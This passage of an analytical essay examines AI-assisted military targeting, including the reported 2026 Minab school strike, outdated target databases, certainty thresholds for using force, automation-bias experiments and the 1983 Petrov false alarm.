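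The last-minute check worked, but how far it can be relied on depends on why it happened. A routine review would probably catch similar errors in future, but one officer's curiosity might not. CNN's sources gave some reason for pessimism when they said, according to The Maritime Executive, that comparable errors had happened before and that the armed services had no joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes.

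### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southeastern Iran. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) describes it as the deadliest reported strike of the war. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that about 120 children were killed, while Keating reports that more than 150 people were killed, most of them children.

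The US military was using Palantir's Maven Smart System to plan its strikes. Maven generates targets, matches weapons to them and assesses the damage afterwards, according to Defense One (2026). It draws partly on the military's own databases. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that Maven condenses hours or days of planning into minutes. American forces struck about 1,000 targets on the first day. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says that Anthropic's language model Claude, built into Maven, suggested roughly that number.

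None of this establishes that AI selected the school. CBS News could not verify whether the military used Claude in the strike, and one of its sources said people still drove the targeting process. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame people. They think the school was on a list of fixed targets that analysts had built over many years, whereas the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. Keating writes that questions about Maven's role remain open, but that outdated data fed into the system probably led to the strike.

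The information was out of date, according to both those who blame AI and those who don't. A Los Angeles Times investigation, summarised by The Decoder, found that the US had once classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and flagged them in a digital tool, but the tool was not linked to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating its entry. The New York Times reported that the satellite images they relied on were seven years old. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years behind schedule.

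The pace of the first day can't fully explain why nobody corrected the entry, because the military had years to check a fixed building. According to Albergotti, the school appeared in public information, and satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. Reviewers would normally have looked at the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. They could have asked for software to compare old and new images, but it is unclear whether anyone did. Commanders could also have used an optional procedure to test the underlying intelligence, but The Decoder reports that nobody has established whether they did. One former intelligence official considered it unthinkable to skip that step on the first day of a campaign.

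The Pentagon has withheld its official findings, which might settle some of these questions. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that the investigation began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded the results in July. So far, there is good evidence that the database entry was outdated, but not of what part AI played.

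### Why a confident model can't make up for old data

A targeting system can only recognise what its data contain. Suppose a system states that a building is a naval facility with 99% confidence, and that it is perfectly calibrated on up-to-date records. The probability that the building is still a valid target is then

p = (chance that the record is still true) × 0.99

Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of military sites change to civilian use each year. A seven-year-old record then has a 0.98⁷, or about 87%, chance of still being accurate. The model's own uncertainty lowers p, the probability that the site is still military, to about 0.86. A better model that was completely certain of its reading would raise p only to 0.87. A photograph taken last month would raise it to nearly 0.99, even with the original model. At any rate of change, the age of the record sets an upper limit on p, even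 if the model is certain.

So a threshold also gives little protection if the reviewer compares it with the stated 99%. The reviewer has to ask how old the record is and lower that figure to account for its age. Livingstone relays a similar warning, that a machine working from bad data will carry out the error precisely.

Palantir has since changed Maven so that it re-reviews the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation, according to a Bloomberg report that Keating cites. How much this helps depends on which sources the system consults. If it returns to the same database, it will again identify the building as a naval facility, just as human reviewers who share the AI's flawed data will repeat its mistakes. Checking the date of every image or looking for the building in other sources could have flagged Minab. Some targeting experts suggest automatically checking targets against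 public services such as Google Maps and having a person examine any conflict.

This kind of comparison would sometimes flag valid targets, because public maps contain errors and an enemy could label a missile depot as a school. But a flag need only prompt a closer look, not cancel the strike, and the delay does little harm when the target is a building that will still be there tomorrow.

### "Near certainty" and "reasonable certainty"

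Militaries set thresholds for using force, usually in words rather than numbers. President Obama's policy guidance of May 2013 covered strikes on suspected terrorists away from active battlefields, in countries such as Yemen. It required "near certainty" that the target was present and that the strike would not injure or kill civilians. On the battlefield, American troops have generally needed only "reasonable certainty" that what they are attacking is a legitimate military target.

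Governments have tightened and loosened these standards several times. In 2014 the White House confirmed that the near-certainty standard did not apply to US air strikes in Syria and Iraq. The first Trump administration replaced Obama's guidance in 2017. The New York Times reported in 2021 that the Trump rules for some countries kept the near-certainty standard for women and children but required only reasonable certainty that a strike would not harm civilian men. President Biden restored the stricter standard in 2022, and the second Trump administration eased the limits again in 2025.

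Nobody has officially translated either phrase into a number for strikes. The nearest equivalent is the scale American intelligence agencies use in their written assessments, where "almost certain" means 95 to 99%. If the threshold is H/(H + B), where H is the harm of a wrongful strike and B is the benefit of a correct one, then H is 19 times B at 95% and 99 times B at 99%. In a campaign against 1,000 targets, all exactly at the threshold, about 50 strikes would be mistakes at 95% and about ten at 99%.

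People also disagree about what such words mean. Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, gave an example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). His office had warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia in 1951. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Two officers could likewise both report reasonable certainty about a building while one was far surer than the other.

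A numerical threshold would remove that ambiguity, but it would be hard to test. Showing that an error rate is below 1% takes about 300 cases, even if none is an error, and a military often doesn't learn whom it killed. In August 2021, an American drone crew followed a white car around Kabul for about eight hours, then destroyed it, believing it carried a bomb. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military admitted the mistake 19 days later, after a New York Times investigation. If nobody had investigated, the strike might have been recorded as a success, and any estimate of the error rate would have been too low.

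The two requirements in Obama's guidance would also need separate confidence figures. If an officer is 95% sure that the target is present and, independently, 95% sure that no civilians are present, the chance that both are true is about 90%. An AI system's single confidence figure for "valid target" may cover only the first requirement. The second depends on who is nearby at the moment of the strike, which a database cannot record in advance.

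Despite these problems, a verbal standard has some of the advantages of a fixed standard of proof in court. Officers know in advance that they can't accept weaker evidence for a target that seems important. A military could keep the verbal standard for this reason and still require the people who prepare a target to write down a probability, the age of the evidence and what would change their minds.

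### Random advice on whether to kill

Even a strict standard protects civilians only if officers can resist a wrong recommendation. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, with two experiments on simulated drone strikes. To make the task feel serious, they first showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction that drone strikes cause. Participants then saw a rapid series of images, each marked with a symbol for friend or foe. One image reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember whether it was friend or foe and decide whether to fire. A robot then gave its opinion, and participants could change their decision.

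Although the robot's advice was random, participants reversed their decisions in most of the cases where it disagreed with them, and they became more confident when it agreed. The advice justified neither reaction, though participants could not have known this in advance. Before hearing from the robot, they were right about 70% of the time. Someone who starts at 70% accuracy and reverses 60% of her answers when random advice contradicts them will be right in only 46% of those cases, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

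The robot's appearance mattered little. In one experiment, a physical robot was no more persuasive than one on a screen. In the other, the most humanlike version earned only modestly more trust than the least humanlike one. Participants may have deferred mainly because they saw the images too briefly to trust their own memories. That would fit Marcoccia and colleagues' film experiments, in which people also followed bad advice about details they could barely recall. It would also mean the result applies less to an officer with an hour to study a photograph.

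The participants were students and people recruited online. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) used a much larger and more varied sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries, who identified aircraft with help from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most inclined to over-rely on it, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew more. If this applies to armed forces, a short introductory course on AI could do more harm than good.

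But neither experiment tested serving personnel, and it isn't clear how their results would differ. Training should make them better at the task and less dependent on advice, while a habit of following orders could make them more likely to defer to it. Defense One (2026) reports a concern that AI discourages experienced analysts from using the intuition that helps them recognise rare exceptions. A good test would give soldiers or analysts a realistic mixture of right and wrong recommendations on cases with known answers, and vary how long they had to decide.

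Reports from the field are worrying but harder to interpret. Keating cites an investigation by the Israeli magazine *+972* into Lavender, a system for identifying members of Hamas. It found that Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for the system early in the Gaza war, although as many as 10% of its identifications were wrong. The Israeli military has denied using AI to identify people as militants. With a 10% error rate, accepting every recommendation makes sense only if the harm of a wrongful strike is less than nine times the benefit of a correct one. Few of the officers involved are likely to have made that comparison explicitly, and it leaves out any bystanders killed in strikes on correctly identified targets.

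### When delay costs lives

The strongest reason to accept these risks is that slow decisions also kill people. In May 1987, the crew of the American frigate USS Stark held fire as an Iraqi jet approached in the Persian Gulf, and the jet's missiles killed 37 sailors. Fourteen months later in the same waters, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The two disasters support opposite lessons about how long a captain should wait before firing.

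A Pentagon official told reporters that AI should help troops identify targets faster and strike them sooner, according to Manila Bulletin's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026). The Jerusalem Post reports that officials argue the US must not fall behind in case it one day has to fight China. If an enemy uses AI to decide in minutes, a force that takes hours may lose ships and soldiers before it finishes checking.

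The argument is sound for some targets. Suppose that B = H = 20 and that an officer is 90% sure a vehicle is a missile launcher about to fire. Striking at once is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 20 = 16. If a perfect check takes ten minutes, and half of all launchers would fire or escape in that time, checking is worth only 0.9 × 20 × 0.5 = 9, so the officer should strike. For a fixed target such as a building, the check might preserve 99% of the benefit, which would make checking worth about 17.8, so the officer should check.

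Speed is valuable against moving targets and immediate threats, but it is a poor reason to use the same fast procedure on fixed targets and skip easy checks. In an opening barrage, a commander may want to hit hundreds of fixed sites at once to keep the enemy from responding, which is a reason to finish the checks before the barrage begins. At Minab, they could have been done at any time since 2019.

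AI could also make more time for checking. Manila Bulletin reports that officials at Special Operations Command described AI more as a way to free up troops' time than to eliminate targets. Whether reviewers get more time to check each target depends on how commanders use the time saved. If 50 reviewers each work eight hours to clear 1,000 targets, they have 24 minutes per target. If faster planning leads the commander to double the number of targets, they have 12. Albergotti reports that the more immediate worry is that reviewers may not keep up, or may give in to pressure to approve targets they haven't had time to vet.

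Experiments on time pressure suggest that hurried reviewers are worse at correcting an AI's mistakes, so their signatures may add little. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses made a similar point to Congress in September 2026. Karen Gibson, a retired general and former director of intelligence at US Central Command, insists in Livingstone's article that a commander, not a machine or an engineer, will always be responsible for a strike. Assigning responsibility that way is sensible, but it doesn't give the commander more time or newer photographs.

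### Petrov's alarm

People who want a human to make the final decision often have in mind Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer whom Keating describes as the ideal "human in the loop". Petrov was on duty on the night of 26 September 1983 when a new satellite warning system appeared to detect the launch of American nuclear missiles. He had minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He correctly reported a false alarm. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as missile launches.

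Petrov's reasoning shows how to weigh an alarm against everything else one knows. Suppose an attack was likely on one night in 10,000, and the satellites would always detect a real one but raised a false alarm on one night in 1,000. Over 10,000 nights, there would be one true alarm and about ten false ones, so any given alarm would have about a 9% chance of being real. Petrov also noticed that the computer showed only five missiles, and he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with so few. If a real attack would look that small one time in a hundred, and a false alarm nearly always would, the chance falls to about 0.1%.

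Petrov was less sure than this calculation suggests, and said many years later that he had put the odds of a real attack at about even. But an even chance was far below any sensible threshold for reporting an attack. Retaliating against a false alarm could have killed hundreds of millions of people, while retaliating against a real attack would have saved few Soviet lives. He could also expect evidence from a separate source, because ground radar would pick up real missiles some minutes later. But waiting for it would have left Soviet leaders less time to respond to a real attack, and deterrence depended on the Americans believing that they would respond.

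Petrov could make this judgment because he knew what the alarm was based on, how new the system was and what a real attack should look like. The commanders who sent planes toward the Chinese ship apparently did not know that a chatbot had identified its cargo. Petrov's success is only one case. An officer who dismissed every alarm would have made the same decision that night, as might one who tossed a coin. To find out whether officers can tell false alarms from real ones, a military has to test them on many simulated alarms of both kinds.
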